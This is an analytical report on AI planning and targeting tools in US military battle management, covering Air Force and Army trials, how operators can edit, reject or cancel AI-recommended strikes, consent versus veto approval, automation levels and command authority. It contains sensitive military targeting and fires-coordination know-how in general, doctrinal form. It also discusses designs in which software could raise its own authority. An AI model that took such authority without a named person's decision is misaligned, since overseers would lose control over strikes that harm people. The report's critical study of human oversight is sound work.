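In the third sprint, the software had to plan a whole operation. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each approach carries different risks and needs different refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting. US, Canadian and British personnel took part, and six companies and one military team supplied software.

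Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that evaluators found 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

The comparison is flawed because 97% is the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. The Air Force didn't publish the other six scores. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley also doesn't say how many plans the evaluators scored, or whether they knew which ones came from software. If they passed 29 of 30 plans from the tool, its score would round to 97%, but a tool with a true rate as low as about 83%, still far better than 48%, could get that result by chance.

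A bigger difficulty is that the 48% is a poor estimate of what a trained staff achieves on familiar problems. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers gave people problems from outside their normal training, allowed them an hour and deliberately put them under stress. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that others were more senior. All of them worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they normally use.

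It may be a better estimate of what happens early in a war, when junior people face problems they weren't trained for. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages on the commander's intent and the performance of various missiles and jammers. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered the details under pressure, while the best tools kept all of them. This advantage should carry over to a real headquarters.

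The tool that scored 97% also relied on its developers, who had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing for the software. The score therefore reflects their preparation as well as the algorithm, and the "under one minute" excludes the time they spent. A crew with equally tidy tables might have scored higher than 48%. In a war, someone would have to prepare the data again whenever a new order or an updated weapons table arrived, quite possibly under the same stress as the battle managers.

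The simulation still could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. But Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of the sprint. Both accounts could be true if weather was mainly a surprise for the crews to handle rather than data for the software. A tool can replan around a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, so the 97% figure does not show that developers had fixed the error Claude described after DASH 2.

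Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes invent. That is encouraging, but a plan can still leave out something important. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who started the sprint as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The 80% figure was an impression, not a measured score, but it suggests that people still had to finish some of the plans.

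Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan. He did not present any of the tools as a replacement for human planners.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's purchases of command and control systems, favours narrow uses of AI, where operators have a good sense of what the result should look like and can check the software's work. That advice is in tension with DASH 3, which deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems. Software has the most to offer on such problems, but people are also least able to tell a good plan from a bad one when the problem is unfamiliar.

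### What the 2026 sprints added

In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for the three earlier tasks into one chain. One company's software proposed actions, a second company's software matched weapons to those actions, and a third company's software built the plans. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one request, but could now complete five or six.

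Errors also accumulate when tools are used in sequence. If each tool is right 97% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, three in a row will all be right about 91% of the time, and 13 in a row about 67%. People may catch some mistakes between steps, but an early mistake can also make every later result wrong. The May experiment could have measured this directly. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports "a remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans during the second week, after developers had acted on the crews' feedback, but it gives no viability score.

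In a later sprint, in July 2026, the teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer or enlisted member led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may attack, during the simulation. This was a useful addition because a plan that follows the rules when it is made may break them minutes later.

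The Air Force must have figures from this sprint. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes laboratory software that assessed the runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools, but gives no numbers for speed, errors or viability. The 97% from September 2025 is still the newest published score, and it may understate what tools built on more recent AI models can do.

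### Capstone 2025 and the British tool

The DASH tools were prototypes that developers wrote in two weeks. In November 2025, the same squadron tested more mature software in Capstone 2025, a five-day experiment at Nellis. The American company Palantir supplied much of that software, including Maverick, which matches weapons to targets.

Operators noticed early that some of Maverick's recommendations were off. The experiment's director told Henley, in *Capstone 2025*, that the recommendations became more accurate after operators changed Maverick's settings to tell it what to prioritise. The problem of weights from the previous section arose here in a live trial. The operators knew enough to see that the ranking was wrong, and they could change it. But "more accurate" may only mean closer to what these operators wanted, and another headquarters with other priorities might have to change the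 settings again.

The crews faced the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders every day, while the organisers added threats, bad weather and air base closures and took away aircraft and weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* and Henley describe. Repetition makes it easier to see whether a tool is improving, but it also meant that operators judged Maverick on the same targets they had used to adjust it. New targets would have been a harder test. The participants generated more than 300 solutions with the replanning tools, but the Air Force did not report how many would have worked.

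British personnel ran their own AI tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel over a shared network and used it to generate courses of action. Tools that different countries built separately are less likely to miss the same things, so comparing them could reveal errors that neither country would find alone, and disagreements between them show a person where to look. Finney called the direct comparison "unparalleled", but the official account does not include either country's results.

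### The brigade that left planning to its staff

An Army brigade seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division had spent a year giving each of its staff sections a language model trained on military doctrine. In April 2026, it took the models to Fort Polk, Louisiana, for one of the Army's most realistic exercises, with a live opposing force. The brigade decided not to use AI to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, wanted a skilled staff to do that work. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*.

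Bell valued the models for other jobs. With their help, the brigade could send a warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's order, so that subordinate units could begin preparing early. In a defensive battle, battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, whereas the brigade normally publishes them at about the time enemy scouts appear. The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and their defence held through three simulated chemical attacks. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources over ten days. The staff used some of the time saved for war-gaming, in which planners act out a plan against a likely enemy response.

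This is one commander's experience, and the brigade did not fight the same battle without AI for comparison. Bell's remark explains why the brigade kept AI out of this task, but he gave no count of bad plans, so we can't tell how badly the models would have done. The brigade also used the models for mission analysis, where the MA-Bench tests had found serious omissions, and faster orders are a gain only if that analysis is sound.

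The findings conflict much less than the headlines suggest. Bell was talking about language models, which work mainly with text. The DASH 3 tools had to calculate fuel, timing and routes, and the Air Force has not said which kinds of AI the companies used for this. The planning problems also differ, because a battle manager mostly combines aircraft, ships and weapons whose ranges and speeds appear in a table. A brigade planner has to know whether a machine gun on one hill can cover the road behind the next hill. That depends on the shape of the ground, which is hard to describe in words. COA-GPT scored well in a strategy game, but this is little evidence that it can plan for ground like that.

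The people differed too, since Bell compared the models with a staff working on its own kind of problem, while DASH 3 compared software with people given a task beyond their experience. Both judgements could be right, and having a language model write the orders while other software calculates routes and timings would fit both sets of findings. Neither case shows how purpose-built software would do against a practised brigade staff on real terrain. Testing that would require running a DASH-style tool at a place like Fort Polk and letting the opposing force attack the plan.

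### What a viability score leaves out

Viability mostly means that forces could carry out a plan. In DASH 1, the Air Force required the software to find actions that were permissible and desirable as well as possible. The published accounts of DASH 3 do not explain how evaluators decided that a plan was "viable and tactically valid", so some evaluators may also have considered whether it was permissible and desirable.

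In the earlier example of the launcher under the trees, one plan is to send a jet that can bomb it in eleven minutes. The plan is viable because the jet has the fuel and the right weapon, and the sky is clear. It could still be bad for several reasons.

A plan that passes may still not serve the commander's intent. If it sends a jet to destroy a launcher, but the commander is saving that jet for a bridge the enemy will cross at dusk, destroying the launcher could do more harm than good. The software and the people in DASH 3 both had the commander's intent in writing, but a written statement rarely covers every trade-off. A pass mark also doesn't measure how well a plan fits that intent.

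The strike may also be unlawful, however well the bomb works. If families are sheltering in a farmhouse beside the trees, the expected harm to them could be excessive compared with the military advantage. A table of weapon ranges doesn't show who is in the farmhouse, so someone has to find out and weigh the harm to them against the value of destroying the launcher.

The enemy's actions can also defeat a plan. An enemy launcher that leaves in nine minutes will escape an eleven-minute plan, and an enemy who expects an air strike may leave a decoy behind. Evaluators who check a plan against a fixed list of targets will miss this. Ohlund said that the July 2026 sprint focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that future experiments would continue with it. This should make the tests more realistic, but it will make scoring harder. Ohlund said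 the crews must decide "when there is no perfect answer", so evaluators can't simply mark their decisions right or wrong.

A percentage also counts all failures equally, even though a late tanker only makes a jet turn back and delays the division, while a rocket that hits a friendly helicopter kills people. A tool whose plans are viable 90% of the time could be safer than one at 97% if its failures all lead to cancelled missions and the other tool's failures are deadly.

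That matters especially for a division's integration centre, because none of the three DASH tasks was clearance of fires. The DASH 3 tools considered risk, fuel, timing and routes, but the published results do not show whether anyone checked the plans against every other aircraft, shell and patrol in the area. A rocket strike on the launcher could be rated viable because the battery is loaded and in range, even though the rocket's path crosses a medical helicopter's route.

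## What can operators change, reject or stop?

The Air Force's sprints scored plans as the software produced them. In a headquarters, people can correct the data, set limits and priorities, ask for other options, edit a plan, reject every plan, withhold the order to fire, cancel it afterwards, or switch the tool off and work by hand. An override is any act by which a person changes, rejects, halts or replaces what the system proposes. Its usefulness depends on what the person knows, how much time is left and whether the control works.

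### Before a plan appears

Operators can first intervene by correcting the data. Suppose the crew of the drone near the enemy launcher has just radioed that the drone is climbing to 9,500 feet, but the database still shows it at 8,000. An airspace officer who heard the call can fix the entry, provided the screen shows which position reports the software is using and how old they are. Once the software has started its search, a correction helps only if the software recalculates. The correction also fails if an automatic feed restores the old altitude ten seconds later.

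People usually set limits and priorities hours before a mission. The weights and hard limits described earlier determine which plans operators see, so whoever changes them needs to know the trade-offs each one involves. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on how to classify human involvement in AI, calls this control anticipatory because the person narrows the range of possible decisions in advance. One of its examples is a car that brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react, so a person can't correct the braking as it happens but can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The paper counts this as control only if people can see how the system behaves and revise the limits. By that standard, the operators who changed Maverick's settings at Nellis in 2025 had control, but an officer who inherits last week's settings and can't see them lacks it.

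### While the plan is on the screen

Once a plan appears, the officer can ask for others while there is still time to strike the target. The software may need only seconds to produce them, so the officer spends most of the time reading. The officer also has to realise that something is missing. Runde and colleagues, who studied the Marines' fire support work, concluded that the key problem was that people didn't know what they didn't know, so they didn't ask for it. For example, an officer who sees only a rocket plan may never ask whether a jet is available. Asking for more plans doesn't help if they all use the same battery at slightly different times.

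Experiments with recommendation tools vary in how much choice they give participants. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews one experiment in which participants checked two plans against a set of criteria and picked the better one. In another, participants playing air traffic controllers could only accept or reject the software's advice.

Editing a plan requires more knowledge, because a small change can have effects elsewhere. If the officer delays the rocket from 14:04 to 14:06, a drone that was clear of its path may have flown back into it. The software therefore needs to repeat the conflict search after every edit, and leaving the plan alone is safer than making an unchecked edit. The search takes only seconds, so separate tools are a bigger obstacle than computing time. During an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025,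 the Army official Joseph Welch said that the airspace tools on trial there were "not tied into" the new artillery software yet (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025, press briefing transcript). A soldier who changed a mission in the artillery software would have needed somebody to recheck the airspace in another program.

An officer who rejects every plan must either make another or let the launcher go. Staff in the second Air Force sprint needed more than five minutes for each course of action. If the launcher will leave in nine minutes and the officer spends four of them reading the software's plans, there isn't enough time left to make a new plan by hand, let alone carry it out. The officer can still reject the software's plans, but doing so means giving up the target. Requiring a written reason to reject a plan but only one click to accept it adds to the pressure to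 accept.

The way a person enters an answer can affect whether they need to form one of their own. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), participants classified soldiers in simulated drone pictures as friendly, enemy or neutral. In one mode, the software displayed its suggestion and the participant chose a category. In another, the software filled in the category and the participant only had to confirm it. Participants made the final decision in both modes, but in the second they could do so without first deciding on a category themselves.

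### Between approval and impact

Approving a plan and ordering a battery to fire can be separate acts. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) lists four cells in the 4th Infantry Division that handle a target before a howitzer fires. A strike cell vets the target, the integration centre chooses the type of weapon, a fire control element picks the artillery unit, and a fire direction cell deals with the gun.

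Every handover takes time but gives another person a chance to notice a mistake. The Army's new software is meant to speed up the whole chain. If it does this by merging steps, fewer people will be able to withhold the order. That might matter little if each cell had been assuming that the previous one had checked, but the remaining people would need to see everything the separate cells used to see.

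The person who gives the order to fire mainly needs to know what has changed since the software made the plan. The patrol may have moved, the drone may not have left, or someone may have come out of the farmhouse. In the rocket plan, there are at most four minutes to check for such changes. An officer has control in name only if they think a click just approves the target but the software treats it as the order to fire.

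After the order, the time left to stop a strike depends on the weapon. The pilot in the eleven-minute plan can turn back at any point before releasing the bomb. A crew can stop an ordinary rocket or shell only before firing it, because they can't call it back during its minute or so in the air. Some missiles carry a data link that lets an operator divert them in flight.

To stop a mission, a cancellation also has to reach the guns. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a large exercise in May 2026 in which a team playing the enemy hit the 4th Infantry Division with jamming and cyberattacks. The division had hub vehicles that could run applications locally when communications were poor. This helps a battery keep working when it is cut off, but the battery could also fire a mission that headquarters has just cancelled. The officer therefore needs an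 acknowledgement from the guns, and a screen that shows "cancelled" as soon as the message leaves headquarters would be dangerously misleading.

### Going back to manual work

A staff can in principle switch the tool off at any time, but it then needs people who can do the work by hand, up-to-date maps and a way to reach everyone in the airspace. The hardest part may be recognising that the tool has gone wrong, since software working from old positions can look normal.

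In September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division moved all its artillery work from the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which dates from 1995, to the new Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), according to the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future*. AFATDS is an imperfect fallback. Breaking Defense reported that soldiers spent over two hours troubleshooting it a few days before the division's first live shot with AXS, because of a fault in how it counted days. If soldiers stop using AFATDS, they will also forget how to work around its faults.

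In the November briefing, Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said staff members were already questioning whether they needed to take so many people forward. A smaller command post is harder for an enemy to find, but it may be too small to clear airspace by voice when the software fails. However, the division also wants applications that run on any computer, so several people could take over when a colleague or a machine is lost. Ellis complained that the integration centre's existing tools each sit on a particular machine "that only one person knows how to operate".

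Runde and colleagues reported that Marine fire support units in 2021 often passed on critical information by voice or marked it on maps by hand. They wanted to replace these methods, which are slow, but using them gave the Marines daily practice in what a more automated staff would have to do in an emergency. A headquarters that wants to remain able to work by hand has to practise regularly without the software. It should also time itself, so that the commander knows how many missions it can still handle that way.

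### What happens when nobody answers

If the officer doesn't respond, a plan is stopped under approval by consent but goes ahead under approval by veto. Baum and Laux compare consent to a gate and veto to a switch. A required signature is still a gate even if the officer signs everything by routine, because no plan can go ahead without it. Under a veto, a plan goes ahead whether the officer watches closely and agrees or has left the room, but the watchful officer would have stopped a bad plan.

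Either arrangement needs a rule for when time runs out. Under consent, the software could delete an unanswered plan, keep it on the screen or send it to another officer. If it keeps the plan, it should check for conflicts again before anyone approves it, because a helicopter could enter the rocket's path in ten minutes.

Under a veto system, a plan goes ahead unless an officer rejects it before a countdown ends, so the veto is only useful if the officer has time to review the plan. If the software allows 30 seconds and an officer needs 20 to read a plan, the officer can review one plan in time. But if six arrive together, the officer can read only one and half of another, and the other four go ahead unread.

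A broken data link has the same effect as no response from the officer. A battery that needs the officer's consent holds its fire, but one that fires unless the officer vetoes the plan will fire. Designers could reduce this danger by running the countdown only while the officer's computer confirms that it is displaying the plan.

Inaction is sometimes more dangerous than action. If a battery is about to fire through a helicopter's route, a warning that goes to the crew unless someone stops it is safer than one that waits for an officer's approval. A single mission can require approval for the shot but send warnings automatically unless someone vetoes them. "Human in the loop" is therefore too vague to describe a whole system, and a buyer would need to ask how people control each decision.

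Armed forces have a practical reason to move from requiring operators' consent towards giving them a veto. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that, in earlier studies, one operator could handle four or five vehicles when the automation needed the operator's consent. Only management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes the action, allowed a large increase. A division that receives hundreds of fire requests must likewise add staff, carry out fewer missions or require less approval.

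Experiments don't show that consent is always better. Rebensky and colleagues analysed results from 41 people, more than half of whom had never operated a drone. At higher levels of automation, participants performed better and had less work to do, though they felt slightly more stress under "veto" than under consent. But in veto mode, the software labelled a target before telling the participant, who could then change the label. That is reasonable for marking a map, where somebody can correct a wrong label a minute later, but it doesn't tell us much about firing rockets.

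A person can also consent to a plan without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 pilots to fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict hidden in an air traffic clearance or in the way the automation carried it out. They often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. An officer who approves "fire at the launcher" could similarly miss that the plan also moves a drone away from a bridge. The approval screen should list everything that will move, close or change, as well as the target.

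### Where recommenders sit on the scales of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely, introduced a ten-level scale for describing these arrangements more exactly. The table paraphrases a later version that Rebensky and colleagues used and adds invented examples.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
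|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Staff plan the strike with maps and radios |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every weapon that could hit the launcher |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows a rocket plan and a jet plan |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows only the rocket plan |
| 5 | Carries it out if the person approves | The battery receives the mission when the officer clicks "yes" |
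| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | The battery receives it after 30 seconds unless the officer clicks "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The officer receives a notice that the mission has gone to the battery |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The officer has to look up the mission to learn of it |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The software reports only the missions it rates as important |
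| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The officer has no part in the mission |

Most recommenders work at levels 2 to 4, or at level 5 if approving a recommendation also sends the order. The ranked lists of weapons in the second Air Force sprint fit level 3. ASTARTE, which returned one complete flight path in its Fort Leavenworth demonstration, was closer to level 4. Raven's proposal to send airspace zones straight to aircrews would be level 6 or 7, depending on whether anyone could object before the crews received them.

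In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a single level of automation can't describe a whole system. They separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. In a recommender, a conflict search may dismiss thousands of pairs of flights as safe without showing them to anyone, and a hard limit may remove a plan without telling the officer. An officer who carefully considers a level 4 suggestion has therefore accepted a lot of level 8 analysis on trust.

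Baum and Laux also object that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more small increase, even though the person's silence prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. Like the "in the loop" label, the scale doesn't record whether the person can edit a plan.

Some systems would move between levels of authority during a mission. The fire support assistant that Runde and colleagues designed at the Naval Postgraduate School in California would switch between monitoring, advisory and automatic modes. In *Extending Cognitive Assistance with AI Courses of Action*, Runde and Godin (2022) set out to study how the assistant should switch modes and what should trigger the switch. In their design, the assistant could recommend which mode to use, and therefore how much authority it should have.

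Letting the software switch between advisory and automatic modes could help a team that is too busy to change the setting. It could also confuse people, because if operators don't respond, a plan might be rejected in advisory mode but approved in automatic mode. A safer rule would let the software reduce its own authority at any time but require a named person to increase it.

### What the Army has shown at Fort Carson

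The Army has tried some of these controls with real guns. Next Generation Command and Control replaces separate systems for artillery, airspace and supplies with applications that share data, including AXS for artillery. DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* reports that the Army planned three versions of AXS, covering fire support, tactical fire direction (deciding which guns fire and with what ammunition) and technical fire direction (calculating how to aim them).

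The 4th Infantry Division tested the system in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. At the first, in September 2025, one howitzer fired one live mission through AXS. Officials said they wanted to validate the system rather than stress it, and soldiers had no choice of weapon. For the second, in November, the division added two guns and a drone. Soldiers had spent a week training AI models to recognise old vehicles on the range as tanks, and a detection could start a fire mission.

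Ellis told reporters at that exercise that the software passed some detections to a person to decide, and that a person also looked at the result when the model assigned high confidence to a tank detection. Welch added that soldiers could quickly reject false targets. When a reporter asked whether people always looked at the target before the decision to fire, Ellis said yes and added, "Today we're still early on." Neither Ellis nor Welch gave a rate of false detections. The models had only one target to find, in a place the division already knew, so the test put little pressure on the people who had to accept or reject detections.

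The airspace was easy too, because the division controlled all of it. The U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026) reports that the fourth exercise, in February 2026, did address keeping helicopters and drones apart, but doesn't explain what users could change.

*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) gives the Army's clearest description of who decides. The models analyze sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander reviews that information and decides whether to order a fire mission, which is approval by consent. At Ivy Mass, the division-wide exercise in May 2026, a fire support officer sent missions to the guns and could follow each one from beginning to end. Being able to follow a mission helps anyone who wants to stop it, but Bailey and Walker do not mention a command for doing so.

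The pace then increased. AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says* reports Ellis as saying that the division needed less than four minutes to process each target at the Project Convergence experiment in July 2026. He also described a 60% increase in the volume of fires. If the same staff handled 60% more missions in the same hours, they would have about 38% less time for each. The software may have saved them more time than that by doing routine work, but Ellis did not say how much of the four minutes was spent on human review.

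On 29 July 2026, the Army announced that it was ready to extend the system to other units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The published accounts of the trials still do not describe how a user edits a recommended mission, sees the rejected alternatives, overrides the software or cancels an order. *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes AXS as safety-critical software whose developers add new features every three months, but it does not describe the override either.

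AXS may well have all these controls. Artillery crews can already stop a mission immediately by saying "check firing" over any radio. But outsiders can't judge from "the commander decides" whether the commander can redraw a rocket's path or can only approve or reject it. AXS gets new features every three months, so the commander's options could also change between training and deployment.

### How to tell a considered approval from a reflex

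A log that says "Approved, 14:02:11" proves only that somebody pressed a button. To judge the decision later, a reviewer needs to know:

- what the screen displayed at that moment, including the age of each position report
- which other plans the officer could see, and which ones the software had removed and why
- the version of the software and the weights and limits in force
- when the plan appeared, when the officer opened it and when the officer approved it
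- every edit, and whether the software searched for conflicts again afterwards
- who approved the plan, and how many others were waiting for the same person
- any attempt to cancel, and when the guns acknowledged it.

The information on the officer's screen at the time of the shot matters most, because the database will have changed before anyone investigates. A reviewer who looks up the drone's position the next day might find a correction that arrived after the shot and blame the officer for ignoring it.

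Even a full log can be misleading about a single mission. An officer who approves a plan in three seconds may have discussed it with the drone crew for ten minutes beforehand, and one who takes two minutes may have been distracted by a phone call. Patterns across many missions are more useful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers AI systems that need human approval, recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If people approve everything as a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than its rules specify.

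A low rejection rate could also mean that the software is very good. The same paper therefore recommends inserting proposals with serious mistakes to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. A division could do this in exercises with the link to the guns disconnected. If 5% of the plans contain a planted error, the chance that 100 plans picked at random include none is about 0.6%. An officer who approves all 100 has therefore almost certainly missed at least one.

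Early on at Fort Carson, the Army had trouble seeing what users did. An internal Army memo about the first prototype warned that "we cannot see what users are doing", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025). Anduril, the company leading the team that built the prototype, said the memo was out of date and that developers had already dealt with the concerns. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the Army also said it had reduced the risks. The memo was about cybersecurity, so fixing the problems it raised might produce a record of who logged in and what they opened, but not of what an officer saw before approving a mission.

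Good records would also protect the software's training. Welch said that soldiers' responses to recommendations help train the models. If a tired soldier accepts 50 detections without looking, the models could be trained to treat all 50 as correct, including the ones that weren't tanks. Developers would need the log to find those approvals and leave them out of the training data.

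## Who holds authority over what the system proposes?

A recommended plan takes effect only when a person with the authority to order it adopts it. An airspace officer may change a rocket's planned path and an artillery officer may assign a different battery, but the battery can fire only when someone with engagement authority orders the attack. Armed forces divide the authority to order attacks, move aircraft and accept risk among several people. Other people, including some civilians at software companies, decide how the recommender works.

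### Six roles in one strike

Under US doctrine, most of this authority starts with the joint force commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) lets that commander engage targets and delegate the authority to do so. When a target appears at short notice, a single aircrew may hold this delegated authority and also find, identify and attack the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) also makes the joint force commander responsible for the airspace, which the airspace control authority runs day to day.

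The last column below uses the invented example of the launcher under the trees.

| Role | What the person decides | Part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Joint force commander | Who may attack what, how much risk is acceptable, and disputes between the commanders below | Delegated attacks on launchers last week |
| Air component commander | How to use the aircraft assigned to joint air operations | Would have to give up a jet |
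| Airspace control authority | How everyone shares the airspace | Has staff who open a path for the rocket |
| Ground commander | Movement and fires in the ground force's own area | Owns the battery and sets its priorities |
| Fire support coordinator | How fires fit the ground commander's plan | Proposes the battery |
| Holder of engagement authority | Whether to attack this target | Orders the attack |

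One officer may fill several of these roles. In an older US Army manual, *Fire Support for Corps and Division Operations*, the artillery commander serves as fire support coordinator, but the force commander remains responsible for fitting fires into the operation. A coordinator who agrees to a plan is confirming that the fires suit the operation, but ordering the attack still requires engagement authority, which the commander may have given to someone else.

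The Air Force and NATO both state that the officer serving as airspace control authority cannot approve or disapprove combat operations. If this officer and another commander can't agree about airspace, the joint force commander decides. If the system gives the airspace staff a "reject" button that deletes the ground commander's rocket plan, they gain a veto that doctrine does not give them. An "object and refer" button would match their authority better, but it helps only if the higher headquarters answers before the launcher leaves.

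The Air Force prefers the air component commander to serve as airspace control authority and to run air defence as well, because the three jobs depend on one another. This speeds up decisions about aircraft, but when a jet and a rocket need the same airspace, the conflict may first go to an officer who is responsible for the jet. The Army and the Air Force argued for nearly ten years before they agreed on a joint fire support doctrine in 1998, partly because the Air Force feared losing control of targeting. A default setting that always moves the aircraft, or always delays the rocket, would favour one side of that argument without either service having agreed to it.

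NATO divides the roles in much the same way, and the British Ministry of Defence publishes the alliance's airspace doctrine for British use. The main difference is that some forces in a NATO operation stay under national control. The joint force commander has only coordinating authority over those forces, which means the commander can require consultation but cannot compel agreement. If a recommender lists an allied jet as available, the commander may only be able to ask for it.

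### When one plan needs several decisions

The rocket plan may appear on the screen as one line with one button, but it contains at least three decisions: to attack the launcher, to move a friendly drone away from whatever it is watching, and to send a rocket through shared airspace. The officer at the screen may have engagement authority for launchers but no authority over the drone, which could belong to the corps. If the rocket climbs past the coordinating altitude, Air Force controllers also have a say.

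The software could treat the officer's click as approval for the whole plan, which is fast but gives the officer powers that nobody delegated. It could instead send each person a separate request and wait. If three people each answer in time 90% of the time, independently, all three will do so on only about 73% of missions. Commanders can avoid some of this waiting by agreeing beforehand, for instance, that the division may move any corps drone on a low-priority task. A division already directs much of its fire using decisions its commander made a day or more earlier. Such an agreement fails if a drone has since received a more important task and nobody has updated its priority.

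Separate approvals cause trouble when the plan changes. Suppose the holder of engagement authority approves the rocket, the corps refuses to move its drone, and the software substitutes the jet. The target is the same, but the bomb arrives seven minutes later and may do different damage nearby. The earlier approval should therefore lapse. It would be safest to tie each approval to one version of the plan and show every approver what has changed. The screen should also show where each approval came from, because an officer who sees three green ticks may assume that three people looked at the plan when two of the ticks came from standing permissions.

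Whose consent is needed can also depend on where the rocket flies. *Joint Airspace Control* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014, since revised) describes high-density zones for crowded airspace over a ground operation. The ground commander normally controls access to these zones, so the software would need their current boundaries to identify whose consent is required.

Doctrine does not settle who has authority over some weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2025) lists as open questions whether a loitering munition counts as fires or as an unmanned aircraft, and who has authority over the airspace when crewed aircraft, drones, loitering munitions and older weapons conflict. A developer still has to put loitering munitions in some category, and that choice could determine whose consent a strike needs. The software may send the request to the artillery staff if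 they are classed as fires, or to the airspace staff if they are classed as aircraft. Planners usually leave small drones out of the daily air tasking order unless their altitude could cause a conflict, so software that looks up owners in that order will find no owner for the drones left out.

Commanders can settle some conflicts in advance by stating how much risk they accept. The 2014 doctrine describes three levels. High risk puts the mission ahead of preserving aircraft and other resources, low risk does the reverse, and moderate risk balances the two. But software needs a number, and many numbers could represent "moderate".

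### Who controls the recommender itself

The person who picks that number may be the commander, a staff officer, an official in the programme office that buys the software, or an engineer at the supplier. The choice can change which plan scores highest, as the earlier example of weighted scores showed.

*Lost in Definition*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes responsibility for such a system as spread among the designers who decide which data it can access, the commanders who define its use, and the institutions that set up oversight. It recommends recording where each system sits in the staff's work, what it may start without approval, and who is responsible when it acts. This is sound advice because each group can otherwise blame another after a bad strike, and a record made beforehand makes that much harder.

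Defence companies already tailor applications and algorithms to commanders' priorities in the U.S. Army's newest command system, Next Generation Command and Control. Anduril does this in the 4th Infantry Division, where it leads the system's introduction, and Lockheed Martin has the same role in the 25th. In June 2026, the Army also put Anduril in charge of the system's common data layer, with Palantir and another software company, Raft, as partners. Engineers who work closely with a division can correct a bad ranking quickly. But tailoring an algorithm can mean choosing its weights, and a commander who says "protect the helicopters" may never learn what number an engineer entered.

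The commander can control the formula without understanding it. The staff could rerun ten old missions with the new settings and show the commander which plans would now come first. If the software lets a helicopter take a risk the commander would have refused, the weight is wrong. Staff officers could then adjust priorities during the battle, but they shouldn't be able to loosen a limit that a higher headquarters imposed.

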